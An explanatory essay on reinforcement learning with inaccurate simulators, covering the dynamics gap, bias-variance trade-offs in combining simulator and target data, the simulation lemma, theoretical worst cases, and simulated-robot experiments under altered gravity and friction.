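# When Data from an Inaccurate Simulator Help or Harm Learning in the Target Environment

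## Simulators, target environments and two kinds of error

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. Engineers use it to control robots, among other things, but trial and error is difficult on a real robot because the hardware moves no faster than real time, breaks, and needs someone to reset it. A simulator, a program that computes how the robot would move, avoids most of these problems. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025), a survey of the field, reports that modern simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. But a simulator's physics is always somewhat wrong, so an engineer with a lot of slightly wrong data and very little correct data has to decide what to do with the wrong data. Using it can produce a better controller than the correct data alone, or a worse one.

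### Policies, dynamics and returns

In the standard setting, described in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a number. The agent chooses its actions with a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to an action and is usually a neural network. The dynamics of the environment are the probabilities of moving to each next state, given the current state and action. One recorded step (state, action, reward, next state) is a transition. An episode is a run of transitions from a starting state to an end, and its total reward is the return. Training aims to find the policy with the highest average return. Many algorithms also discount later rewards a little. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward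 of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86.

An agent that knew the dynamics and the rewards could calculate the best policy without collecting any data, provided the states and actions were few enough to list. Usually it knows neither, so it has to learn about each action from a finite number of transitions. The source of those transitions therefore matters a great deal.

The Hopper, a one-legged robot that exists only in software, is a convenient example. It is a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, and its task is to hop forward. Gymnasium's *Hopper*, a documentation page, describes the version in a widely used library of test problems. The policy receives eleven numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the three joints, and six velocities. It returns three torques, one for each joint, which act for 0.008 seconds before the next decision.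 Each step earns a reward of 1 for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for large torques. The episode ends if the torso drops below a height of 0.7 (it starts at 1.25) or tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Otherwise it runs for 1,000 steps, or eight seconds. A Hopper that stands still for the whole episode has a return of about 1,000, and one that travels at two metres per second has a return of about 3,000. One that topples after half a second gets about 60 for staying upright and little else.

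### The dynamics gap

The target environment is the system in which the policy must ultimately perform. It may be a physical robot or a simulation accurate enough to replace one, which is why some authors call it the high-fidelity environment. A low-fidelity simulator is a fast program that needs little compute and whose dynamics differ from the target's. In *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025) include simplified physical models, linearised equations of motion and learned "world models" in this category, and they treat the resources needed to run one as negligible compared with those needed to collect target data.

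Suppose the target is the Hopper under ordinary gravity and the low-fidelity simulator is the same Hopper with gravity doubled. If both start in the same mid-air state and receive the same torques, their vertical velocities differ by about 0.08 metres per second after one step of 0.008 seconds, which hardly matters. After a tenth of a second, they differ by about one metre per second. The two robots then land at different times and speeds, and torques that would stop the fall in one may not stop it in the other.

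This difference is the dynamics gap. Aljalbout and colleagues define it as the distance between the simulator's and the target's probabilities for the next state after a given state and action, averaged over the states and actions that occur in the target environment. Errors in situations the robot never meets therefore don't add to the gap. In practice people often report a parameter instead, such as "gravity at twice its value", which is easier to state but gives less information about which situations the error affects.

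*ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of test problems, defines off-dynamics reinforcement learning as learning from plentiful simulator data and few target data when the two environments differ only in their dynamics. The states, actions and reward rule are the same in both. Most roboticists face a broader problem, since a real robot's cameras and sensors also differ from their simulated versions, but this narrower one isolates the effect of wrong physics.

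Experimenters introduce wrong gravity on purpose, but other gaps arise from the simplifications built into simulators. Most simulators treat robots and objects as perfectly rigid, although real links bend and vibrate. They replace contact between surfaces with simplified formulas, which Aljalbout and colleagues single out as especially troublesome in tasks such as grasping. They rarely model the battery, although a motor's available torque drops with the voltage. Some of these simplifications are deliberate choices to make simulation faster. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, points to simplified contact and coarse time steps, which can produce motion that looks plausible but is physically inconsistent with what a real robot would do. Engineers can check for a dynamics gap by replaying the same sequence of commands in the simulator and on the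 hardware and comparing the responses, as *Physical AI* (2026) recommends. Typical signs of a gap are overshoot, sluggish tracking and unexpected slipping.

Training can make matters worse because it searches for whatever earns reward. If an error in the contact formulas lets the simulated Hopper push off harder than is physically possible, a policy that relies on the error will score well in the simulator but fall over in the target environment.

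### Help and harm

One natural way to judge a simulator is to run the same policy in the simulator and the target environment and compare the returns. Aljalbout and colleagues call the difference the performance gap. The gap is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether the simulator was worth using, because a policy that loses half its return in the target environment may still outperform any policy the engineer could have trained without the simulator.

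To determine whether simulator data help or harm, we compare two policies in the target environment, one trained with simulator data and one trained only on the scarce target data (target-only training). Simulator data help if the first policy has a higher return than the second, and harm if it has a lower return. How either policy performs in the simulator is irrelevant. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2018) proposed essentially this definition for machine learning in general, but also required that both sides use the same learning algorithm, since otherwise a difference between algorithms can be mistaken for an effect of the data.

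With no target data, the baseline of target-only training yields a policy no better than a random one, and almost any simulator will beat it. With abundant target data, the baseline is already good, and adding simulator data can make the result worse even if the dynamics gap is small. Whether a simulator helps or harms therefore depends on the amount of target data, and a claim that a simulator is accurate enough is incomplete without that amount. In their test problems, Lyu and colleagues limit the target data for walking and hopping robots to 5,000 transitions (40 seconds of motion in the Hopper) because existing algorithms can learn good policies from a large target dataset without a simulator.

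Wang and colleagues note that more target data also have an opposite effect. The additional data make it easier to tell which parts of the simulator data agree with the target, so an algorithm that checks for agreement is more likely to avoid harm.

### Bias and variance in one estimate

Suppose an engineer wants to estimate the Hopper's average forward speed in the target environment under a fixed policy. The speed varies from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 1. The engineer has 100 target episodes and 10,000 simulator episodes, all independent. Because the simulator's physics is wrong, the average speed in the simulator differs from the true one by b.

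An estimate can miss the truth for two reasons. Variance is the random error that comes from having few samples; for an average of n samples with standard deviation 1 it equals 1/n, and it shrinks as data are added. Bias is the systematic error, here b, and it is the same however many episodes the simulator runs. The random part averages to zero, so the two parts do not interact when the error is squared, and the average squared error is simply

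squared bias + variance.

The average of the 100 target episodes is unbiased and has a squared error of 1/100 = 0.01. The average of the 10,000 simulator episodes has bias b and a squared error of b² + 1/10,000. If b = 0.05, that is 0.0025 + 0.0001 = 0.0026, about a quarter of the target-only error, so the inaccurate simulator gives the better estimate. If b = 0.2, it is 0.04 + 0.0001 = 0.0401, about four times the target-only error.

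In the second case, a million simulator episodes at b = 0.2 reduce the error only from 0.0401 to 0.040001, and no number of episodes can reduce it below b² = 0.04. Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026) point out more generally, in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, that an average of simulator samples converges to the simulator's mean, which differs from the target environment's.

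Simple pooling averages all 10,100 episodes together. At b = 0.2 its squared error is 0.0393, barely better than the simulator alone, because 99% of the pooled episodes are simulated and the 100 target episodes have little effect on the average. Pooling eventually gets worse as simulator data accumulate. Adding 10 simulator episodes to the 100 target episodes lowers the error slightly, to 0.0094, but adding 100 raises it to 0.015, and adding 10,000 raises it to 0.0393.

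A better plan is to average each group separately and then choose how much weight each average deserves. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, state the weight that minimises the squared error. For n target samples and N simulator samples with these assumptions, the share that should go to the simulator average is

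(1/n) / (b² + 1/n + 1/N).

At b = 0.2 the right weight on the simulator is about 0.20, compared with 0.99 under pooling, and it reduces the squared error to 0.0080, a fifth less than with target-only estimation. So even a simulator that does serious harm when its data are pooled contains some useful information.

The formula depends on b, which the engineer does not know. The obvious way to estimate b is to subtract the target average from the simulator average, but that difference contains all the noise of the target average. In the example, its standard deviation is about 0.1, so a true bias of 0.05 is undetectable and one of 0.2 is only just detectable. Oberst and colleagues show that, in general, estimating the bias is at least as hard as estimating the original quantity when the simulator and target estimates are independent. They also show that using the rough estimate of b in the formula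 keeps the worst-case error within a fixed multiple of the target-only error. This method still does worse than target-only estimation at some values of b, typically those large enough to increase the error but too small to detect. The error from pooling has no such limit, and Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026) warn in *Introducing the b-value* that weighting by precision, which amounts to pooling here, is not robust when the bias is large.

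Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, found a similar obstacle in problems where a learner chooses repeatedly among a few actions with noisy rewards. They describe two situations with identical prior data but different best actions. Any learner that gains by trusting the data in the first situation does worse in the second, even if the prior data are unlimited. An upper bound on the bias, obtained from an outside source, makes a safe gain possible.

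If the engineer has 10,000 target episodes instead of 100 and the simulator is unchanged, the target-only error drops to 1/10,000 = 0.0001. The simulator with b = 0.05 still gives an error of 0.0026. That was about three quarters lower than the target-only error with 100 episodes, but it is 26 times the target-only error with 10,000. The table lists the squared errors, with 10,000 simulator episodes in every row.

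| Target episodes | Bias b | Target-only | Simulator-only | Simple pooling | Best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.0100 | 0.0026 | 0.0025 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.0100 | 0.0401 | 0.0393 | 0.0080 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.0026 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |

In the last row, even the best weighting gains only about 4%, too little to show at four decimals. At b = 0.05, simulator data change from helping to harming at about 385 target episodes when used alone and at about 417 when pooled with the target data. Pooling helps when b² is smaller than 1/n + 1/N. With 100 target episodes, the bias must therefore be below about 0.1, and with 10,000 it must be below about 0.014.

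Roboticists do something close to this example. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes a method for estimating a policy's average real-world performance from a few hardware trials and many simulated ones, using paired trials to correct the simulator's bias. Learning a policy is harder because the algorithm makes a very large number of such estimates, for instance of the return that would follow each possible action, and each round of training builds on the last. But learning can also tolerate more error, because an error in the estimates changes the policy only if it changes which action appears best.

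### Ways to use simulator data

Simulator-only training, also called zero-shot transfer, trains a policy on simulator data alone and deploys it unchanged, so the full bias remains. Pooling trains one policy on both kinds of data, often with an adjustable share of each. Correction methods reweight, penalise or discard simulator transitions according to how well each one fits the target's dynamics. Control variates use the correlation between simulator and target data to cancel part of the random error in a target estimate, so the simulator data serve only to reduce noise. Algorithms can also use the simulator to guide exploration, choosing which actions to try in the target environment and training the final policy on the results.

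## Small problems in which a larger simulator error does less damage

In a problem with a single decision, it is easy to work out by hand when a simulator's error changes the choice of action. Suppose a robot has to pick up a part. In the target environment, grip A succeeds 60% of the time and grip B 50%. A success earns a reward of 1, a failure earns 0, and the episode ends. An engineer tries both grips in a simulator enough times to make random error negligible, then deploys the one that did better. The table compares four simulators the engineer might have.

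| Simulator | A in simulator | B in simulator | Larger error | Sum of errors | Grip deployed | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 | A | 0.60 |
| Swapped | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 | B | 0.50 |
| Lopsided | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 | A | 0.60 |
| Near miss | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.12 | B | 0.50 |

The both-high and swapped simulators are each off by 0.20 on both grips, but the engineer chooses the better grip, A, with the both-high simulator and the worse grip, B, with the swapped one. The lopsided simulator has the largest single error in the table, and the engineer still chooses grip A. The near-miss simulator is within 0.06 on both grips, but the engineer chooses grip B.

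The outcome depends on which grip scores higher in the simulator. B overtakes A only if the simulator overestimates B, relative to A, by more than 0.10, the real difference between them. In the both-high simulator the two errors cancel. In the lopsided simulator the error favours A, the better grip, so a larger error in the same direction would do no harm. In the near-miss simulator the errors have opposite signs and their sizes add up to 0.12, just enough to reverse the order.

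With ten real attempts per grip and no simulator, the engineer would choose B about a third of the time, and the deployed grip would succeed about 57% of the time on average. The average is higher with the both-high and lopsided simulators and lower with the swapped and near-miss simulators. With 100 real attempts per grip, the engineer would choose B only about 8% of the time and average 59%, so even a good simulator could improve the result only slightly.

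The size of the error does matter if the engineer wants to correct it with real data. Suppose the engineer pools 1,000 simulated attempts per grip with some real ones. With the near-miss simulator, A has the higher pooled average once there are more than 200 real attempts per grip. With the swapped simulator, this takes more than 3,000. Neither simulator is worth using this way, because 200 real attempts per grip would identify A about 98% of the time without any simulator.

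An error in the right direction can even make simulated data more informative than accurate data. Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025), in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, studied a learner that must identify the best of several actions with high confidence and starts with a stock of possibly biased old data. They proved a lower bound on the number of new trials it needs. For each inferior action, and ignoring constants, N old trials can replace at most

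N × (gap in the old data / real gap)²

new ones, and none if the old data put the inferior action ahead. Their rewards follow a normal distribution, so the formula applies only roughly to the two grips. It gives at most one real attempt saved per attempt in the both-high simulator, about 20 in the lopsided simulator, whose gap is 0.45 instead of 0.10, and none in the other two.

However, the engineer can't tell which row of the table applies. Yang and colleagues show that the obstacle Cheung and Lyu found for repeated choices also applies to identifying the best action, so the learner again needs an upper limit on the bias. Even with a limit, data from a good simulator don't always help. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) proves that, for a learner trying to lose as little reward as possible while it learns, old data on an action can lower the theoretical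 minimum loss only if the action's old average is below the best action's real average by at least the limit on the bias. Grip B has a rate of 0.70 in the both-high simulator, which is above A's real 0.60, so its data fail this test whatever the limit. The engineer would be right to trust that simulator but can't safely do so, because if errors can be as large as 0.20, it fits a target environment where A succeeds 60% of the time and B 90% just as well.

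### The simulation lemma

Most tasks take many steps, and small simulator errors can add up. The usual way to bound the total is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It measures the error at each step by the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the Hopper stays upright with probability 0.70 in the simulator and 0.69 in the target, and otherwise falls, the distance is 0.01.

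Suppose this distance is at most e for every state and action, the rewards are the same in both environments and lie between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is g. The value of a policy in a state is its average discounted return from there. The lemma then guarantees that the value of any fixed policy differs between the two environments by at most

g·e / (1 − g)².

(Some authors add up the absolute differences in probability instead, which doubles the distance, and their formula has an extra 2 in the denominator.)

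To prove the lemma, let D be the largest difference, over all states, between the policy's values in the two environments. A policy's value in a state is the immediate reward plus g times the average value of the next state. The immediate rewards agree, so any difference comes from the next state. Part of it comes from the two environments leading to different next states. They disagree on at most a share e of the probability, and values range from 0 to 1/(1 − g), so this part is at most g·e/(1 − g). The rest comes from the same next state having different values in the two environments, and is at most g·D. So D is at most g·e/(1 − g) + g·D, and solving for D gives the lemma.

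With g = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the bound is 99. The largest possible value is 100, so the lemma rules out almost nothing, even though the simulator is 99% right at every step.

Some of that slack comes from the proof. It lets the environments drift apart by a fresh 1% of probability at every step, so after 200 steps they would disagree on 200% of it, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, tracked the probability the environments still share. At least 99% remains after one step, 98% after two and about 37% after 100. This gives the bound

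1/(1 − g) − 1/(1 − g(1 − e)),

which is about 49.7 for the same numbers. Nobody can lower it further without extra assumptions, because a two-state example reaches it exactly. In the target, a robot stands for ever and earns 1 per step, for a value of 100. In the simulator, it has a 1% chance at each step of falling into a state with no reward and no way out, and its value is about 50.3.

Both bounds apply to a single policy in two environments. The loss from deploying the simulator's best policy depends on two errors, one in the value of that policy and one in the value of the truly best policy. Lobel and Parr show that this loss is at most twice the bound, or about 99.5 out of 100 for these numbers.

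An upper bound limits the damage but does not predict it. In the grip problem, the equivalent bound on the loss is the sum of the two errors, which the table lists, and it holds in every row. If it were below 0.10, the engineer would be certain to choose A. The both-high and swapped simulators both have a bound of 0.40, but the first causes no loss and the second causes a loss of 0.10. Ranking simulators by their bounds would be a mistake, because the near-miss simulator has the smallest bound in the table and does as much harm as the swapped one.

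The bound also ignores the sign of each error and how often the policy encounters it. The proofs in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) use an exact version of the lemma that keeps both. For a fixed policy, the difference in value equals g/(1 − g) times the error in the expected value of the next state, averaged over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator. Positive and negative errors can therefore cancel, and an error in a state the policy never reaches in the simulator has no effect. The paper, which concerns the cost of unsafe behaviour, finds that the dynamics gap increases the amount of real data needed to certify a policy only when the simulator is optimistic, meaning that the real cost is higher than the simulated one. A pessimistic simulator with an equally large error requires no extra data.

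### Errors that leave values unchanged

The exact version of the lemma contains an error in values, and a large error in probabilities need not cause an error in values. Suppose the Hopper's next step ends with it landing on the left half of a mat, landing on the right half, or falling. Each landing state has a value of 10, and falling has a value of 0. The true probabilities are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, so the average value of the next state is 8. A simulator with probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 is at a total variation distance of 0.6 from the truth, but its average is still 8. A simulator with probabilities 0.7, 0.05 and 0.25 is at a distance of only 0.05, but its average is 7.5.

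*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines this formally. Given a set of policies and a set of functions that assign a number to each state, two models are value equivalent if, for every policy and function in those sets, the immediate reward plus the discounted average of the function over next states is the same in both models. A model can therefore be wrong about everything else and still give the same answers as the true environment in any calculation that uses only those policies and functions.

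The room for simulator error shrinks as the sets of policies and functions grow. With ten states and two actions, a table of transition probabilities has 180 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues show that requiring equivalence for two sufficiently different policies and five such functions leaves at most 100 free dimensions, and that using ten functions instead leaves only the true dynamics. Because the policy changes during training, a simulator may be harmless for the final policy but misleading for earlier ones, or the reverse.

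They also prove that an engineer who tunes a restricted model to predict transitions as accurately as possible may miss a model in the same family that is value equivalent to the real system. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) makes the related point that, in random systems, a simulator's predictive accuracy need not track the real performance of the policy trained in it. It proposes a different criterion, that the best policy in the simulator should also be the best policy in reality. The both-high and lopsided simulators meet this criterion, but the near-miss simulator doesn't.

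A stricter criterion would require the simulator to rank every pair of policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two sets of dynamics exploitable if some policy beats another under the first set and loses to it under the second. It proves that if a policy set includes all small adjustments to some policy, two sets of dynamics are exploitable on it unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them makes every policy equally good. Neural-network policies, which training adjusts in tiny steps, roughly fit this description. So we should expect nearly every imperfect simulator to reverse some pairs. The practical concern is whether those pairs matter, since a reversal between two poor policies does no harm if training ends up with neither.

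### One wrong entry in the simulator

*PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) proves that a simulator whose dynamics are wrong for only one state and action may not reduce the amount of real data needed at all. In this setting, the states and actions are finite in number, an episode has a fixed length, and the total reward lies between 0 and 1. The learner doesn't know which state and action the simulator gets wrong. It can compute with the simulator without limit, and only real episodes are counted.

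The proof uses an environment with one starting state and many actions, each of which leads to its own second state. Every second state gives a reward with probability one half, except for a special one that gives a reward slightly more often. In the simulator they all give a reward with probability one half, so exactly one of its reward probabilities is wrong. With 1,000 actions there are 1,000 possible target environments, one for each position of the special state. The same simulator differs from each of them in one reward probability, so it contains no information about which one is real. The learner has to try the actions in the real environment. If the special state gives a reward 10 percentage points more often than the rest, this takes on the order of 100,000 episodes, as it would without a simulator.

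Jiang also gives a more intuitive example, in which a robot on a grid must find the one gate in a wall to reach a reward, and the episode ends if it hits the wall. If the simulator has no gate, it is wrong in only one place, but the robot still has to test the wall position by position. A simulator with the gate in the wrong place is no better, because the robot could have guessed that position without the simulator.

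An optimism condition rules out these cases. It requires that after any subset of the simulator's wrong entries is replaced with the true dynamics, the best achievable return in the simulator is still at least as high as in the real environment. A simulator with both the true gate and a false one meets this condition, because removing the false gate leaves the true one open. A simulator with only a false gate does not, because removing that gate leaves no way through.

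Under this condition, the learner can find the best policy in the simulator and run it in the real environment. If the policy earns about what the simulator predicted, the learner keeps it. If it earns much less, some of the wrong entries must lie along its path, so the learner collects data there, corrects the simulator and starts again. The number of real episodes depends on the number of wrong entries, the length of an episode and the required accuracy, but not on the number of states or actions. If the condition fails, the guarantee weakens gradually, and the learner gets close to the best return in the worst of the partly repaired simulators. For simulators that can't be edited, Jiang gives a second procedure that ends the simulated episode whenever the learner reaches an entry known to be wrong. This can lower the return, because the learner then avoids that entry even if the best real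 policy passes through it.

The learner must also alternate between the simulator and the real environment. Jiang proves that if it collects all the real data without consulting the simulator, the simulator does not reduce the amount of real data needed, even when the optimism condition holds.

This differs from the result on safety costs, where optimism was the harmful error, because the tasks are different. A learner searching for a good policy will try an action the simulator overrates and discover the mistake, but it may never try one the simulator underrates. An engineer certifying a policy has already chosen it, and an optimistic simulator makes it look safer than it is.

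### What the learner has to know in advance

Jiang's simulators are correct almost everywhere, but simulators more typically have small errors everywhere. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether data from such a simulator can reduce the number of target transitions a learner needs. In this off-dynamics problem, the learner has a dataset from the simulator or another source environment and must find a policy whose return in the target is within ε of the best. Without the source data, the best known methods need on the order of H³SA/ε² target transitions, where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions.

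Their first theorem is that in the worst case the source data don't reduce this by more than a constant factor, even if the learner knows that the dynamics gap is small. The proof repeats a construction like Jiang's at many states. From each ordinary state the agent occasionally moves to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, or to a bad one, which gives none. The two are equally likely in the source environment whatever the agent does, but in the target one action at each ordinary state makes the good state slightly more likely. The source data look the same whichever action that is, so they can't help the learner find it.

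With episodes of H = 20 steps and ε = 0.02, a total variation distance of 0.0024 is enough for the worst case to occur. A version of the simulation lemma for fixed-length episodes guarantees that the simulator's best policy is within ε of optimal if the distance is below about ε/H², here 0.00005. The worst case therefore begins at about 48 times that distance.

Their second theorem gives conditions under which the source data help. For each state and action, the dynamics must either match exactly or differ by at least a known amount β. The learner must also be able to reach every state and action in the target with probability at least σ. Their algorithm first explores the target just enough to find where the dynamics differ, then uses source data where they match and concentrates its target data on the rest. The main term in the number of target samples needed falls from H³SA/ε² to H³B/ε²,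 where B is the number of state-action pairs whose dynamics differ. If 6 of 64 pairs differ, the term falls by about 90%. The initial search takes on the order of H²S²A/(σβ)² transitions, which doesn't depend on ε, so the method is most useful when the required accuracy is high. When the search would take too many transitions, the algorithm ignores the source data and does about as well as target-only training.

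Qu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid with 16 states, four actions and 20-step episodes, in which the target had three traps that the source lacked. It found the best policy after about a million target transitions, sooner than a strong target-only method. It performed only slightly worse when they set β to 0.45 and the true value was anywhere from 0.05 to 0.4. However, a million transitions is 50,000 episodes for a 16-state problem, far more data than a roboticist would have.

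Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dropped both conditions in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*. They argue that real gaps between source and target dynamics vary continuously, so the two rarely match exactly or differ by a clear margin, and that a robot can't safely visit every state. Their learner needs only an upper limit ν, for each state and action, on the sum of absolute differences between the source and target transition probabilities. It calculates a limit on each action's value from the target data alone and another from both datasets, with an allowance for the possible bias, and uses the tighter one.

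Their result is the closest many-step counterpart of the grip problem. For each state and action, let Δ be the return the agent loses by taking that action once instead of the best one. The source data reduce the total reward lost during learning only where Δ is larger than a multiple of ν, and that multiple grows with the length of the episode. Where ν is too large, the algorithm ignores the source data and keeps the guarantee of target-only learning. A nearly matching lower bound shows that the comparison with Δ is not specific to their algorithm. The same simulator error can therefore be harmless at a state where one action is far better than the rest, but too large for the source data to help at a state where two actions are almost equally good.

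With 20-step episodes and Δ = 1, the upper bound requires ν to be below 1/8,000, ignoring constant factors, and the lower bound allows about 1/400. These thresholds describe what a learner can guarantee from ν alone, so a simulator with much larger errors may still help in practice. Wu and colleagues also give a version for a learner that doesn't know ν, but its guarantee can be worse than that of target-only learning by a factor of H√(SA), which is 160 on the 16-state grid.

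### Are the worst cases rare?

A roboticist could reasonably object that simulators aren't designed to hide the one good action. Qu and colleagues make a similar point about their own theorem. Its difficult targets differ from the source by an amount tailored to the required accuracy, and they call such cases "rare in practice". Their example supports this, because the required accuracy of ε = 0.02 is 0.1% of the maximum return of 20. An engineer content with 90% of the best return may get it from the simulator alone. Aljalbout and colleagues note that transfer can succeed without exact dynamics if the policy is robust to the differences.

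The objection is right about the theorems, which show that no method can guarantee savings on every problem but don't show how often savings occur. However, the failure they depend on, in which the simulator leaves out or undervalues the best option, doesn't require an adversary. A rigid-body simulator can't reproduce a movement that works because a real leg flexes, so training in it will never produce that movement, however accurate the simulator is otherwise.

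Order reversals don't require worst-case errors either. Suppose the simulator's errors on grips A and B are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The simulator then ranks B above A about 36% of the time, slightly more often than ten real attempts per grip would. With a standard deviation of 0.06, it does so about 12% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.20 but the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the figure is about 13%. Because the grips share most of the error, a simulator with errors more than three times as large ranks them almost as reliably.

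Shared errors are plausible when the simulator gets something like gravity wrong, because gravity affects every policy. They are less plausible when the mistake is in contact formulas that only one grip relies on. Even gravity affects some movements more than others, and in the simulated robots of the next section, the return doesn't fall steadily as the gap between simulator and target widens. In a single decision, an error can reverse the ranking of two actions only if it exceeds the difference in their values, so small errors cause small losses. Over hundreds of steps, small errors at each step can add up to a large error in the value of a whole policy, so a reversal can cause a larger loss.

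## Three simulated robots trained under the wrong gravity or friction

Engineers rarely know exactly how wrong their simulator is, which makes it hard to study how the size of the error affects the final policy. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using a second simulation, with a known difference in physics, as the target environment. *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Liu, Neary and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that mixes data from two such environments. The final version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in February 2026, includes a large test of this kind. Its simulator-only and target-only baselines alone show a good deal about when inaccurate simulator data work better than scarce target data.

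The three robots, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, are simulated in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine. Walker2d is a flat figure like Hopper, but with two legs. HalfCheetah runs on a front leg and a back leg. Unlike the other two, it earns reward only for forward speed, minus a penalty for large torques, and its episode continues if it falls over.

The simulator is each robot under normal physics, and the target is the same robot with gravity or friction multiplied by 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 2 or 5. In a "2× gravity shift", for example, a policy trained under normal gravity has to work under doubled gravity. The 15 main settings are Hopper under the five gravity shifts, and Walker2d and HalfCheetah each under the five friction shifts.

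Target-only training uses 100 target steps per policy update and a million in total, which allows 10,000 updates. For the Hopper, that is 0.8 seconds of motion per update and a little over two hours in total. Simulator-only training uses 100 times as many steps per update, all from the simulator, for a total of about nine days of hopping under the wrong gravity.

### The learner

Both baselines use REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992 and one of the simplest ways to train a neural-network policy. It repeats five steps:

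1. The policy network reads the state and outputs a mean and a spread for each motor's torque. The learner draws a random torque accordingly and applies it, and carries on like this until it has a full batch of steps.
2. For every step in the batch, it adds up the rewards that followed. Each reward counts 3% less for every step of delay.
3. A second network predicts this sum from the state, and the learner subtracts the prediction. A positive difference means that things went better than expected after that torque.
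4. The learner adjusts the policy network so that torques with positive differences become more likely and torques with negative ones less likely, in proportion to the difference.
5. It discards the batch and starts again with the new policy.

The fourth step is noisy. Suppose a Hopper earns 1 per step for staying upright, regardless of its speed. If it never falls, the discounted sum is 1/0.03, or about 33. If it falls after 20 more steps, the sum is about 15. Every torque in those last 20 steps therefore gets a poor score, even if it had nothing to do with the fall. These errors average out over many falls, but a batch of 100 steps contains only a few falls at most, so target-only updates are right on average but individually unreliable. With 100 times as many steps, simulator-only updates would have about a tenth of the random error if the steps were independent, which they aren't quite,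 but they improve the policy for the wrong physics.

### How the comparison works

The random seed, a number that fixes the initial network weights and all the random draws in a training run, can determine whether a robot hops or topples. Liu and colleagues therefore ran each method with 20 seeds in each main setting and compared the average final returns in the target environment.

They used the bootstrap to judge whether a difference in averages was real. From each method's 20 returns, the bootstrap draws 20 at random with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all, and computes the difference between the two averages. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms a confidence interval. Simulator-only training was significantly better than target-only training if the whole interval lies above zero, and significantly worse if the whole interval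 lies below zero. If the interval contains zero, the result is neutral.

### Help, harm and the size of the gap

Simulator data were neutral or helpful for Hopper under gravity shifts and Walker2d under friction shifts, but harmful for HalfCheetah under friction shifts. On HalfCheetah, simulator-only training had a significantly lower average return at every friction level from 0.5 to 2 times normal, and its return dropped sharply at 5 times normal.

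The HalfCheetah result is odd because the harm appears even at 0.8 and 1.2 times normal friction. Those are the smallest gaps in the experiment, and the learner had 100 times as much data to compensate for them.

Even within a single robot, the benefit did not shrink steadily as the simulator's error grew. The Hopper appeared to gain more from simulator data at a 2× gravity shift than at a 0.5× shift. Gravity is wrong by a factor of two in both cases, but the absolute error is larger at 2× (9.8 metres per second squared instead of 4.9). Liu and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict when zero-shot transfer will work.

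Judging by the bootstrap alone, I would put more weight on the comparison between robots than on this one, because the bootstrap tests each setting against target-only training, not against the other settings.

The ranking of the two Hopper settings could therefore be partly due to chance. The contrast between Walker2d and HalfCheetah is more reliable, because the two robots were trained with the same friction multiples, learner and amount of data, and the results went in opposite directions.

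### The spread between runs

Even where simulator-only training had the better average, its returns varied widely across seeds, especially for the Hopper and Walker2d at shifts between 0.8 and 2. This matters to an engineer who trains one policy and deploys it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that simulator-only runs average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 500, and target-only runs average 700 with a standard deviation of 100. With 20 seeds each, the difference is statistically significant, but a single simulator-only run has about a 28% chance of doing worse than a single target-only run.

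More simulator data may not narrow this spread. They reduce the noise in each update, but two runs can still learn different ways of hopping that score equally well in the simulator and very differently in the target. Nobody has tested whether this explains the spread here. If it does, a little target data would help a lot. An engineer could train five policies in the simulator, try each for one target episode and keep the best. With the invented numbers, and ignoring noise in the trials, the best of five would average about 1,580 and the trials would use at most 5,000 target steps.

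Liu and colleagues also trained a reference learner on 15 times as much target data, or 15 million steps, which for the Hopper is about 33 hours of motion. It generally did much better than target-only training on the scarce data, but in some settings simulator-only training matched or beat it. For example, simulator-only training did better on the Hopper at 1.2 times normal gravity, although results again varied widely between seeds.

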